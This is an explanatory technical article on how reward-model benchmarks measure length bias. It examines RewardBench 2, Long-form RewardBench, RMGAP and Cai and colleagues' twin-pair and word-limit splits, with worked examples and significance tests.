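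| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with a rejected response | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains a factual error | 84.6 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | It breaks a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | The solution is incorrect | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It handles a harmful request wrongly, usually by complying | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different request | 98.4 |
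| Ties | 102 | It is incorrect, while several other answers are correct | 81.2 |

Random scores would put the chosen response first 25% of the time, instead of 50% as for a pair. Ties is scored differently because a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several correct answers. A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

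The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The top model scored 84.1, and *Skill-RM* has since reported 85.0 for its own judge, which uses the language model Qwen3.5-27B. Weighting also affects the ranking here. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 78.4, but weighting the domain scores by number of prompts would give Gemini about 80.4 and the Skywork model about 84.4. Gemini's strengths are in two of the smaller domains, Math and Precise Instruction Following, and it trails in Focus, the largest.

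In Precise Instruction Following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model. If they came from different models, a well-written response that broke the prompt's rule might be compared with a poor one that obeyed it, and it would be unclear which should score higher. Malik and colleagues also removed rules that damaged the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. In other domains they mixed source models, partly because they found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. For Factuality, they tried both approaches and found no clear difference in difficulty.

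The responses were not matched for length. In Safety, the chosen response is usually a refusal and the other three comply. In the paper's example, the chosen response is a short refusal and the others are guides to building a tattoo gun. Always picking the shortest response would probably do well in Safety, and always picking the longest would do badly.

### Long-form RewardBench: is length part of quality?

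*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on much longer responses. The responses come from more than 15 language models. For four of the five subsets, GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt and scored the responses against them. The team then matched one response with three lower-scoring ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to confirm that it was better than all three. For the fifth subset, Reasoning, the team checked whether the final answer was correct and used ordinary pairs.

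The chosen responses are longer on average in every subset:

| Subset | Chosen (tokens) | Rejected (tokens) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 1,463 | 1,013 | +44% |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 995 | 640 | +55% |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | +33% |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 | +33% |
| Reasoning | 6,182 | 5,878 | +5% |

Huang and colleagues argue that this does not necessarily indicate a bias towards verbosity, because detail is crucial in long-form writing and longer responses often contain more useful information. This is reasonable, since someone who asks for a full report may be right to reject a two-page one. A benchmark that removed every length difference would leave out part of what makes a long-form response good.

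But the benchmark offers little way to test this argument. AI judges chose the labels in the four subsets with large differences, and those judges may overvalue length. The difference is only 5% in Reasoning, where correctness decided the label. This suggests that the judges overvalue length but doesn't establish it, because extra detail may matter less in mathematics than in an essay. As in RewardBench, the source of a response is also a clue to its label, because many chosen responses come from large commercial models and most rejected ones come from smaller models.

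The format also affects how to read the overall score. Random guessing would score 25% in four subsets and 50% in Reasoning, for an average of about 32% when weighted by the number of prompts.

A second test in the same paper controls length much better. The researchers generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and inserted false or harmful statements to make the rejected versions. To make the chosen versions, they inserted similar but true or harmless statements at the same places. The two responses in each pair therefore have nearly the same length and wording. When GPT-4o judged the pairs, it generally became less accurate as the responses grew longer and was worst at finding errors in the middle. A Skywork reward model was less sensitive to length but did best when the error came near the end.

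### RMGAP: changing the prompt instead of the response

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids the need to match lengths. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in features such as formality, technicality and conciseness. Another model then wrote four prompts, each best suited to a different response. For example, a terse, formal response best suits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while a casual, longer one best suits a request to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop.

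Every response is the chosen one for its own prompt and a rejected one for the other three. The length-only rule picks the same response all four times and is right once, so it scores 25%. In pairwise comparisons it scores 50%, because each pair of responses appears twice, with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. The same holds for any other rule that ignores the prompt, including one that recognises the source model. The six reward models that Cai and colleagues tested with empty prompts would score at chance here if they ignored the prompt.

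In the paper, the best model scored 69.97% on pairwise comparisons, and the highest four-way accuracy was 49.27%. The benchmark measures whether a response suits a request, but a drawback is that it gives no credit for detecting a factual error.

The table compares the designs. Where it gives no figure for the length-only rule, average lengths are not enough to calculate one.

| Design | Main difference between chosen and rejected | What stays the same | Length-only rule |
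|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | Source model and quality | Prompt | 79.1% |
| RewardBench, AlpacaEval Length | Source model and quality | Approximate average length of each source model's responses | No figure |
| RM-Bench, normal | Correctness | Style and, in most pairs, source model | No figure; near 50% if lengths match |
| RM-Bench, easy and hard | Correctness and style | Prompt and, in most pairs, source model | At most 100% on easy, at least 0% on hard |
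| RewardBench 2 | Depends on the domain | Source model in Precise Instruction Following | No figure; chance is 25% |
| Long-form RewardBench | Judged quality, or correctness in Reasoning | Prompt | No figure; chance is about 32% |
| Long-form error-insertion test | Truth or harmlessness of short insertions | Surrounding text and position | Near 50% if the insertions have similar lengths |
| RMGAP | Fit to the prompt | The same four responses for every prompt | 25% of four, 50% of pairs |

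## How were a quality split and a length split built from the same data?

Cai and colleagues built both evaluation sets by rewriting their OpenAssistant test pairs, on which the length-only rule scored almost 60%. They used GPT-4o to turn these pairs into a quality split, then reused some of the rewritten text for a length-instruction split.

### From one labelled pair to twin pairs

In an invented example, a user asks how to get red wine out of a white cotton shirt. The chosen response has 80 words and recommends blotting the stain, treating it with dish soap and hydrogen peroxide, rinsing with cold water, and keeping the shirt out of the dryer until the stain is gone, because heat sets it. The rejected response has 70 words and recommends salt followed by an ordinary wash.

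1. GPT-4o rewrites the chosen response twice. The instruction asks for a similar meaning at a different length, and the new version may be longer or shorter. Suppose the two versions have 60 and 110 words.
2. GPT-4o compares each version with the original chosen response and answers that one of them is better or that they are equal. Presumably a version passes if the answer is "equal".
3. GPT-4o expands the rejected response, here to 130 words, and separately compresses it, here to 30. Cai and colleagues used a separate prompt for each because GPT-4o is poor at controlling length directly.
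4. GPT-4o compares the expanded and compressed versions with the original rejected response, using the same question as in step 2.
5. A program checks the lengths. The expanded rejected response must be longer than the first version of the chosen one, and the compressed rejected response must be shorter than the second.

The result is a set of twin pairs:

| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Longer response |
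|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 80 words | 70 words | Chosen |
| First twin | 60 words | 130 words (expanded) | Rejected |
| Second twin | 110 words | 30 words (compressed) | Chosen |

Each prompt contributes one pair in which the longer response is correct and one in which the shorter one is. The length-only rule therefore scores exactly 50%, no matter how often people chose the longer response in the original data.

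Both twins keep the label given by the people who ranked the original responses. GPT-4o compares each rewritten response only with its own original, and no step checks whether the new chosen response is still better than the new rejected one.

Length can still be a clue in a less obvious way. In the example, a rule that picks whichever response is closer to 80 words gets both twins right, because the rejected responses have more extreme lengths than the chosen ones. The construction only guarantees that "pick the longer one" and "pick the shorter one" are useless, so this pattern can occur but doesn't have to.

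The prompts given to GPT-4o may also leave a clue to which response was chosen. GPT-4o wrote every chosen response with the general rewriting prompt and every rejected response with the expansion or compression prompt. If expanded text tends to sound padded and compressed text tends to sound clipped, a model that scores ordinary prose higher could do well without distinguishing better advice from worse. Expanding and compressing the chosen responses with the same two prompts would have removed this clue.

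### One pair of rewrites with a word limit

For the length-instruction split, Cai and colleagues left out the rejected response and used the two versions of the chosen response, which should be equally good. They added a word limit to the prompt, set between the two versions' lengths so that only one version satisfies it.

In the example, the versions have 60 and 110 words, and the limit could be 85. The new prompt begins "Answer the following instruction using 85 words or less" and continues with the question about the shirt. The 60-word version is now the chosen response, and the 110-word version is the rejected one. With "85 words or more", the labels would be the other way round. (The published range for the limit includes both ends. A limit of "110 words or less" would be a mistake, since both versions obey it.)

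A score on the length split is hard to interpret unless the prompts include both "or less" and "or more" limits. If every prompt said "or less", the shorter response would always be the chosen one, and a model could score 100% by always picking it. Always picking the longer response would likewise score 100% if every prompt said "or more".

Cai and colleagues work through only the "or less" case, but three pieces of evidence suggest that they also used "or more". First, when they describe the split, they refer readers to their definition of a length constraint, which covers both wordings. They had added "or more" when they extended LIFT, an earlier training dataset that only had maximum lengths.

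The scores of their ordinary reward models are also consistent with a mixture of "or less" and "or more" limits. The six models they trained without length instructions scored between 49.04% and 52.88% on this split. One of them, the Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct model, picked the longer response in about 84% of the original pairs, by the earlier estimate. It should have scored far below 50% if the limits were all "or less" and far above 50% if they were all "or more", but it scored 51.77%.

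The third piece of evidence is the number of pairs. Cai and colleagues do not state the sizes of the splits, but we can estimate them from the published percentages, as with the original set. For two Qwen2.5-1.5B models, all eight quality scores and all eight length scores match whole numbers of correct verdicts out of 312. The quality split has two pairs per prompt, so 312 pairs means 156 prompts. Each prompt has only one pair of rewritten chosen responses, so 156 prompts can yield 312 length pairs only if each pair appears twice, presumably once with each limit.

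Quality scores elsewhere in the paper fit about 370 pairs better than 312, so the quality split may have changed between experiments. But even 370 quality pairs would come from only about 185 prompts, too few to supply 312 length pairs with one limit each. The length split therefore almost certainly used both limits, probably in roughly equal numbers.

The estimate also suggests that only about half of the original 368 prompts, or slightly fewer, ended up in the quality split. The rest may have failed one of the checks, in which case the split overrepresents questions whose answers GPT-4o could lengthen and shorten without changing how it judged them.

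### What simple rules score

The table shows the scores of several simple rules, assuming that each pair in the length-instruction split appears once with each limit. The last column shows what the scores would be if all the limits were "or less".

| Rule | Original set | Quality split | Length-instruction split | "Or less" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the longer response | 59.78% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
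| Pick the shorter response | At most 40.22% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Judge the content perfectly and ignore the limit | Depends on label errors | 100% if the labels are right | 50% | No fixed score |
| Pick the shorter response for "or less" and the longer for "or more" | No limits to read | No limits to read | 100% | 100% |
| Count the words and compare them with the limit | No limits to read | No limits to read | 100% | 100% |

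With both word limits, the same two responses appear twice in the length-instruction split with the labels swapped, as in RMGAP. Any rule that ignores the limit therefore scores exactly 50%, even if it judges content perfectly.

The fourth row of the table is a weakness, however. Because the limit always lies between the lengths of the two responses, a model can get every pair right by detecting whether the prompt contains "less" or "more", without using the number or estimating the length of either response. A perfect score therefore shows that a model responds correctly to the direction of a limit, but not that it can tell 85 words from 300.

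Cai and colleagues also built a separate test in which the number does matter. They took original pairs whose chosen response was shorter and gave each pair eight "or less" limits. If the chosen response has 60 words and the rejected one has 90, the limits are 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 and 110 words. Neither response meets the first two limits, only the chosen one meets the next three, and both meet the last three. A good reward model should give the chosen response a larger advantage at the middle limits than at either end, where the two differ only in content. A model that reacted only to the word "less" would give it the same advantage at all eight limits.

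### How 60% on twin pairs can mislead

The quality split has equal numbers of chosen-longer and chosen-shorter pairs, so p in the earlier formula is one half, and the pooled accuracy is the plain average of the two accuracies. The length-only rule therefore scores 50%, but a pooled score can still hide a length bias. A model that is right on 95% of the chosen-longer pairs and 25% of the chosen-shorter pairs averages 60%, the same as a model that is right on 60% of each.

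Reporting both accuracies would distinguish them. It would also help to report the share of prompts on which the model gets both twins right. The two accuracies limit the range of this share but don't determine its exact value.

| Model | Chosen longer | Chosen shorter | Pooled | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-only rule | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% on average |
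| Invented model with a length bias | 95% | 25% | 60% | 20% to 25% |
| Invented model with equal accuracies | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% to 60% |

Over 100 prompts, the model in the third row gets 25 of the chosen-shorter twins right, so it can get both twins right on at most 25 prompts. It gets only 5 of the chosen-longer twins wrong, so it must get both right on at least 20. Its pooled accuracy is ten points higher than a coin flip's, but its share of prompts with both twins right is no higher than a coin flip's.

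The last row has a wider range because equal accuracies can come from different patterns. If the model gets both twins right for 60 prompts and both wrong for 40, it judges each prompt the same way at either length. If it gets both right for only 20, the rewriting changes its judgement on the other 80, half in each direction. Checking for length bias by comparing only the two accuracies would miss this inconsistency.

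Cai and colleagues summarise the quality split with a single accuracy. Publishing the other two numbers would not have required any new data.

A gap between the two accuracies is also better evidence of length bias on twin pairs than on length-sorted subsets. Labels can be less reliable in one length-sorted subset than in the other, but twin pairs share one label. If people preferred the worse response, a perfect judge of quality will be marked wrong on both twins, so its accuracy will fall equally in both directions. Its gap should be zero as long as the rewriting did not make either response better or worse.

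### How well do the checks work?

To test whether the labels still held after the rewriting, Cai and colleagues gave 20 volunteers 10 randomly chosen pairs each from the quality split. The volunteers agreed with the labels in 181 of 200 judgements (90.5%). If the judgements are independent, the true rate is probably between about 86% and 94%, allowing for sampling error. Most labels therefore seem to match readers' judgements of the rewritten content. A model that judged content exactly as the volunteers did would score only about 90%.

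The volunteers were told to consider only the semantic quality of the responses and disregard length and format. This suits a split meant to test judgements of content, but it means the 90.5% figure is not evidence of what people would prefer in ordinary use, where a reader may reasonably want a shorter answer or a clearer layout. The figure also depends on how well people can ignore length when asked.

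The figure is a pooled accuracy, so like a model's, it can hide a difference between pairs where the chosen response was longer and pairs where it was shorter. If the sample was evenly divided between the two, the same figure could come from volunteers agreeing with 98% of the labels in the first group and 83% in the second. That would suggest that expansion had sometimes made the rejected response the better one, or that the volunteers were influenced by length. Separate figures for the two groups would show any such difference, and a second volunteer's judgement on each pair would show how often volunteers disagreed with each other.

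Agreement of 90.5% is also rather high for pairs that started as the first- and second-ranked replies to a question, since those replies may have been close in quality. The rewriting may have widened the difference, for instance by polishing the chosen response or cutting too much from the compressed one. The labels would then be reliable, but the pairs would be easier to judge than the originals. The volunteers compared chosen with rejected responses, not rewritten responses with their originals, so we can't tell from their answers whether this happened.

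The instruction for expanding the rejected response is more likely to cause problems. GPT-4o has to add "relevant details or elaborations" while keeping the original meaning, and relevant detail often makes an answer better. In the example, GPT-4o might expand the advice about salt by adding that the shirt should stay out of the dryer until the stain has gone. That was one of the most useful points in the chosen response, and the 60-word version of that response may have dropped it. A reward model that prefers the expanded response would be marked wrong, even though its judgement might be correct.

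In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues divide a response's appeal to a judge into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and is independent of length, and information mass, the amount of information in the response, which depends on length. Their experiments indicate that length affects judges' verdicts by changing the information mass. The expansion prompt is meant to leave desirability unchanged but explicitly asks for more information, so the twins don't separate length from information.

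The mathematics test in *One Bias After Another* avoids much of this difficulty, because extra words cannot make a correct answer worse than an incorrect one. The aim is only that verbosity should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer, not that the model should be completely neutral about length. In OpenAssistant, by contrast, "rejected" means only that people ranked a response second, and a few more good sentences might change that ranking.

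GPT-4o's comparisons in steps 2 and 4 should catch some of these cases, but not all. Cai and colleagues describe the comparison as a check of semantic equivalence, yet they prompt GPT-4o to judge which response follows the instruction better and has the higher overall semantic quality. Two equally good answers with different content would pass. For example, a version of the chosen response that recommended baking soda instead of hydrogen peroxide could count as equal.

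GPT-4o also has a length bias, which Cai and colleagues give as a reason for checking its output. But their program checks only length, so the quality check still relies on GPT-4o.

This bias could make the chosen-shorter twins easier and the chosen-longer twins harder. Suppose GPT-4o gives longer responses a small bonus and passes only the versions it rates as equal to the original. An expanded rejected response would then pass only if its content had become slightly worse, enough to cancel the bonus, and a compressed one only if its content had become slightly better. Added detail that the check missed would instead make the chosen-shorter twins harder. The two errors might partly cancel, but a single agreement rate from 200 judgements cannot measure either.

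## Why did the two splits disagree?

Cai and colleagues first tested six ordinary reward models, whose preference training used only OpenAssistant pairs, on both splits. ("Base" models start out knowing only how to continue text, while "Instruct" models have already had training in following requests.)

| Starting model | Quality split | Length-instruction split |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 59.14% | 52.41% |
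| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.75% | 51.77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 54.26% | 52.24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.31% | 52.88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 59.04% | 51.92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.59% | 49.04% |

The models scored slightly better than chance on quality and about at chance on length. The length scores are unsurprising, since any model that ignores the word limit should score about 50%. These scores led Cai and colleagues to suggest that if a reward model favours long responses but can't apply a limit, teaching it about limits might reduce the bias by making its implicit handling of length explicit.

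After training on pairs with word limits, the models scored 85% to 95% on the length split, so they had learned the limits, but they scored only 50% to 63% on the quality split. For most of the models, quality scores had hardly changed, which is weaker than Cai and colleagues' conclusion that the models had learned length at the expense of quality.

### How training pairs get a word limit

The training data builds on Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT), a method from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024). That paper's researchers, at Meta and New York University, wanted chatbots that obey word limits, which GPT-4 Turbo broke almost half the time in their tests. LIFT starts from ordinary preference pairs and drops any whose responses differ by fewer than ten words. It makes two new pairs from each of the others:

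1. The first has a limit ten words above the length of the longer response. Both responses obey it, so the label stays the same.
2. The second has a limit drawn at random from between the two lengths. Only the shorter response obeys it, so the shorter response becomes the chosen one, whichever response people preferred.

In the earlier wine stain example, the chosen response had 80 words and the rejected one, which recommends salt and an ordinary wash, had 70. A limit of 90 words leaves the label unchanged, but a limit of 75 reverses it, because only the rejected response is short enough.

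Reversed labels are common, because people usually chose the longer response. The LIFT researchers started with 3,200 OpenAssistant pairs and dropped 223. The chosen response was longer in 1,894 of the rest and shorter in 1,083. Their rule reverses a label whenever the chosen response is longer, so it should have reversed 1,894 of the 5,954 new pairs. (The paper gives the number as 1,083, apparently by mistake.)

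LIFT uses only maximum lengths, so when only one of the two responses meets the limit, the shorter one is always preferred. Cai and colleagues therefore added minimum lengths and called the result LIFT-plus. With "75 words or more", the 80-word response about the stain is preferred and the label doesn't change.

They then trained models on three variants of the LIFT-plus pairs in which only one response obeys the limit:

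- **Reversed labels:** the response that people rejected obeys the limit, so it becomes the chosen one.
- **Unreversed labels:** the response that people chose also obeys the limit.
- **Empty prompts:** the labels are unreversed, but the words "empty prompt" replace the question, leaving only the limit.

Each model also trained on the original pairs without limits. If contradicting people's choices damages a model's judgement of content, the reversed labels should do the most harm.

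### Did learning length harm quality?

The table gives accuracy on the quality split, with the change from ordinary training in brackets:

| Starting model | Ordinary training | Reversed labels | Unreversed labels | Empty prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 59.14% | 58.78% (−0.36) | 59.41% (+0.27) | 58.33% (−0.81) |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.75% | 60.11% (−0.64) | 63.17% (+2.42) | 61.02% (+0.27) |
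| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 59.04% | 51.34% (−7.70) | 57.71% (−1.33) | 50.27% (−8.77) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.59% | 60.11% (+4.52) | 56.65% (+1.06) | 57.97% (+2.38) |

Six of the twelve scores on the quality split were lower than with ordinary training, and six were higher. The average change was −0.7 points, or +1.0 without Llama-3.1-8B-Base, the only model whose score fell on all three variants. Over the same twelve comparisons, accuracy on the length split rose by 33 to 46 points.

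Reversed labels don't explain the pattern. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got its best quality score with reversed labels, and the largest fall in the table came with empty prompts, where no label is reversed.

Improved length scores with flat quality would mean something different from improved length scores with lower quality. If quality stayed flat, training on limits failed to reduce the bias but did no damage, and a developer who needs a model to obey limits could still use it. If quality fell, the developer would have to weigh one ability against the other. The first description fits both Qwen models and arguably Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose scores rose, while only Llama-3.1-8B-Base lost quality. In their preprint, Cai and colleagues describe most of the quality scores as similar to or lower than those of ordinary models, which is close to what the table shows. In their poster for the 2026 ICLR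 conference, they make the stronger claim that learning length "often" leads to overfitting at the expense of quality.

Five more comparisons use the full LIFT-plus data. With OpenAssistant, quality rose by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base and by 10.9 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. With Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons as the original pairs, quality fell for all three models tested, by 0.6, 5.1 and 4.8 points. These three results are better evidence of harm. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the three models, had improved on every OpenAssistant variant, so any harm seems to depend on the data. Across all 17 comparisons, quality rose in eight and fell in nine.

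Cai and colleagues also rely on accuracy curves recorded during training. For two models trained with reversed labels, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy rose quickly on the length split and slowly on the quality split. After length accuracy peaked, quality accuracy fell slightly and then levelled off.

The early part of these curves makes sense because Singhal and colleagues had found that the training pairs reward models learn most easily tend to be those where the longer response won, and a word limit is an even simpler clue. The later decline is harder to interpret because many models get worse late in training as they memorise their data, and the graphs include no ordinary model for comparison. The final scores don't suggest much damage either, since the Qwen model finished 0.6 points below its ordinary counterpart and the Llama model finished 4.5 points above.

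A third set of curves, for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, does include the ordinary model. At first, the LIFT-plus model gained on length while trailing on quality. After about 60 steps, its length accuracy dropped sharply and its quality accuracy rose. This looks like competition between the two abilities and is the best evidence for the paper's interpretation. Yet the LIFT-plus model finished ahead of the ordinary model on both length (67.6% against 53.5%) and quality (68.9% against 58.0%). Cai and colleagues call this an isolated case that may depend on the model.

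### When is a difference larger than noise?

Suppose a model gets 60% of 370 pairs right. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 370), or about 2.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, either way, from 55% to 65%.

But the quality split consists of twin pairs, so its 370 pairs come from only 185 prompts, and a model's verdicts on the two twins are related. Two invented models from the previous section, both with 60% accuracy, illustrate the effect. One judges each prompt the same way at either length, so it gets both twins right for 60% of prompts and both wrong for 40%. The second twin adds no information, which leaves 185 independent observations and widens the interval to about 7 points either way.

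The other model has a strong length bias, with 95% accuracy on chosen-longer twins and 25% on chosen-shorter ones. If it gets both twins right for 25% of prompts, it gets exactly one right for 70% and neither for 5%. Because most prompts contribute exactly one correct verdict, the total varies little from sample to sample, and the interval shrinks to about 3.7 points. In the extreme case, the length-only rule gets exactly one twin right for every prompt, so it scores exactly 50% on every sample. A narrow interval on twin pairs can therefore result from length bias.

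To compare two models on the same pairs, it is better to look at the pairs than at two separate intervals. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to tell them apart. McNemar's test uses only the others. Let b be the number of pairs that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. If the models are equally accurate, each of these b + c pairs is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin flip. The test statistic is

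(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 (1.96 squared) would occur by chance less than about 5% of the time.

The same calculation gives the smallest difference in accuracy that passes the test. If D is the share of pairs that exactly one model gets right, and n is the number of pairs, the difference must exceed 1.96 × √(D/n). For 376 pairs, this is 4.5 points when D is 20%, 5.5 points when it is 30%, and 7.1 points when it is 50%. Cai and colleagues do not publish D. It should be about 50% if the two models have accuracies between 50% and 60% and their errors are unrelated, but it would usually be lower for related models.

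By this standard, only two of the twelve changes in quality, the falls of 7.7 and 8.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Base, are clearly larger than noise. The rise of 4.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is borderline at best. Within each row, all three changes are also measured against the same ordinary model, so an unusually high or low score for that model would shift them together. This may partly explain why one Llama model fell three times and the other rose three times. The table also doesn't show how much each score would vary if training were repeated with a different random seed.

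McNemar's test assumes independent pairs, which twins are not. A bootstrap by prompt deals with this:

1. List the prompts, keeping both twins and both models' verdicts together.
2. Draw as many prompts as there are on the list, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the difference in accuracy between the models on this new sample.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

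For example, suppose two models judge 376 pairs from 188 prompts. Only the new model is right on 60 pairs, and only the old one is right on 38. The new model leads by 22 pairs, or 5.9 points, and McNemar's statistic is 22² / 98, or 4.9, which passes the test. The bootstrap result depends on how the 98 pairs are distributed among the prompts:

| Where the models differ | Approximate 95% interval for the lead |
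|---|---|
| One twin from each of 98 prompts | 0.8 to 10.9 points |
| Both twins of 49 prompts, always in the same direction | −1.4 to 13.1 points |

In the second row, the new model gains both twins for 30 prompts and loses both for 19. These are only 49 independent differences, so the lead could be chance. The interval can also become narrower. After a correction for length bias, a model often gains the chosen-shorter twin of a prompt and loses the chosen-longer one, and these changes cancel within the prompt.

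Researchers need the individual verdicts to run either test, so publishing them is more useful than reporting results to another decimal place. *One Bias After Another* gives bootstrapped 95% intervals with its reward-model accuracies, but the tables of Cai and colleagues have no intervals.

### Obeying a limit is not the same as ignoring length

The splits disagree mainly because one measures whether a model follows a length limit in the prompt, while the other measures whether it ignores length when length doesn't affect how good the response is. Noise cannot explain the disagreement, since scores rose by more than 33 points on one split and barely changed on the other.

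A simple invented reward model shows how a model can have the first ability without the second. Its score is the quality of the response, plus 0.02 for every word, minus 3 if the response breaks a stated limit. Suppose the chosen advice in the wine stain example is better by 1 point.

| Pair | Advantage of the correct response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First twin: chosen 60 words, rejected 130 | 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 | Wrong |
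| Second twin: chosen 110 words, rejected 30 | 1 + 1.6 = +2.6 | Right |
| "85 words or less": 60 words against 110 | 3 − 1.0 = +2.0 | Right |
| "85 words or more": 110 words against 60 | 3 + 1.0 = +4.0 | Right |

The model gets both length-instruction pairs right but only one of the twins. The quality split contains no added limits, so the penalty of 3 never applies there, and increasing it would not help. Removing the length bonus of 0.02 per word would correct the model's error on the first twin. If the model had neither the penalty nor the bonus, it would get both twins right and score about 50% on the length-instruction pairs.

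Cai and colleagues found the same separation in real models. They rewrote each chosen response at three increasing lengths, keeping the meaning similar, and scored all three with no length limit in the prompt. Scores from both the ordinary and LIFT-plus models rose with length. The LIFT-plus version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 95.19% on the length split, so it could follow limits very well and still favour longer text when the prompt had no limit.

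They also ran the test with the eight increasing word limits described earlier. The LIFT-plus models gave the shorter, chosen response a larger advantage at the middle limits, where only that response met the limit, so they were using the number to some extent and not only the word "less". The advantage should have returned to its original level once both responses met the limit, but it did not. The models' judgements of content therefore depended partly on a limit that no longer distinguished the responses.

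### One response, two prompts

Cai and colleagues' remedy changes what the model compares. An ordinary reward model learns from two responses to one prompt. Their response-conditioned model also learns from one response with two prompts, only one of which has a word limit. Each original pair supplies two of these comparisons:

- The chosen response should score higher with the plain prompt than with a limit it breaks. In the example, the 80-word response should lose points if the prompt asks for 60 words or less.
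- The rejected response should score higher with a limit it obeys than with the plain prompt. The 70-word response should gain points if the prompt asks for 90 words or less.

Write x for the plain prompt, x₁ for the prompt with the broken limit, x₂ for the prompt with the obeyed limit, and y_c and y_r for the chosen and rejected responses. Apart from any weighting between the two terms, the loss for one original pair is

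L = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_c) − r(x₁, y_c)) − log sigmoid(r(x₂, y_r) − r(x, y_r))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with prompts in place of responses. Training combines it with the ordinary loss on the original pairs.

Both scores in each bracket are for the same text, so the invented reward model's bonus of 0.02 per word cancels out, as does any other part of the score that depends only on the response. The new comparisons can therefore teach a model about limits without rewarding a general preference for long responses.

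But the new comparisons can't penalise a term that cancels, and training on the original pairs still rewards it. The loss therefore doesn't explain why length bias should shrink. It may shrink because the new comparisons force the model to use the prompt, which is the only difference between the two sides. The ordinary models hardly used the prompt, and a model that uses it more may also judge better whether a response answers the question. Repeating the empty-prompt test on the new models would be one way to check this conjecture.

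These scores are from the quality split in the 2025 preprint. ODIN, an earlier method, adds terms to the training objective to separate length from quality.

| Starting model | Response-conditioned | ODIN | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 69.55% | 56.12% | 59.14% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 71.47% | 63.56% | 60.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 70.74% | 60.90% | 54.26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.07% | 67.55% | 59.31% |
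| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 70.51% | 60.37% | 59.04% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.44% | 60.90% | 55.59% |

The response-conditioned models also scored 85% to 93% on the length split, about as high as the LIFT-plus models, so learning length and judging quality don't have to conflict. In the three-length experiment, the response-conditioned models' scores varied less than those of the other models. In the eight-limit test, the chosen response regained its original advantage.

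### Are the columns comparable?

The percentages in different columns appear to come from sets of different sizes. All the ordinary and ODIN scores match a whole number of correct verdicts out of 372 or 376 pairs. So do the quality scores of the twelve word-limit models, which makes those comparisons reasonably fair. But five of the six response-conditioned scores match a whole number out of 312 pairs, and not out of 372 or 376. If the smaller set left out about 60 difficult pairs, part of the improvement would come from an easier test.

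The smaller set is unlikely to account for the whole gain. If the 312 pairs are a subset of the 376, and the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model got all 64 missing pairs wrong, its 209 correct verdicts would give it 67.0% on the smaller set, still below 72.44%. The same extreme assumption would erase the gain for Qwen2-1.5B-Base, but a model that usually gets more than half of the pairs right is unlikely to have missed all 64.

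Comparisons are safer when the scores come from sets of the same size. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, all three scores are consistent with a set of 376 pairs, and the response-conditioned model leads the ordinary one by 16.5 points. Cai and colleagues also tested two Qwen2.5-1.5B models, whose scores are all consistent with 312 pairs, and found leads of 9.0 points for the Base model and 14.1 for the Instruct model. All three leads pass McNemar's test even if D is 50%. The two larger leads would pass even if the twins always agreed and the effective number of pairs were only half as large.

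With Anthropic's comparisons as the training data, the leads are smaller, at 2.6, 2.9 and 6.1 points, again on 312 pairs. The first two could easily be chance. The advantage over ODIN is also less certain. It ranges from 0.3 to 9.8 points across these six equal-sized comparisons, and only the largest clearly exceeds the noise.

### What happens with only half of the new data?

Cai and colleagues trained four models with only one of the two kinds of new comparison:

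| Starting model | Chosen half only: quality | Chosen half only: length | Rejected half only: quality | Rejected half only: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 55.59% | 36.22% | 58.78% | 45.83% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 57.71% | 44.87% | 59.31% | 45.51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 50.53% | 32.69% | 50.27% | 44.87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.13% | 33.65% | 58.51% | 37.18% |

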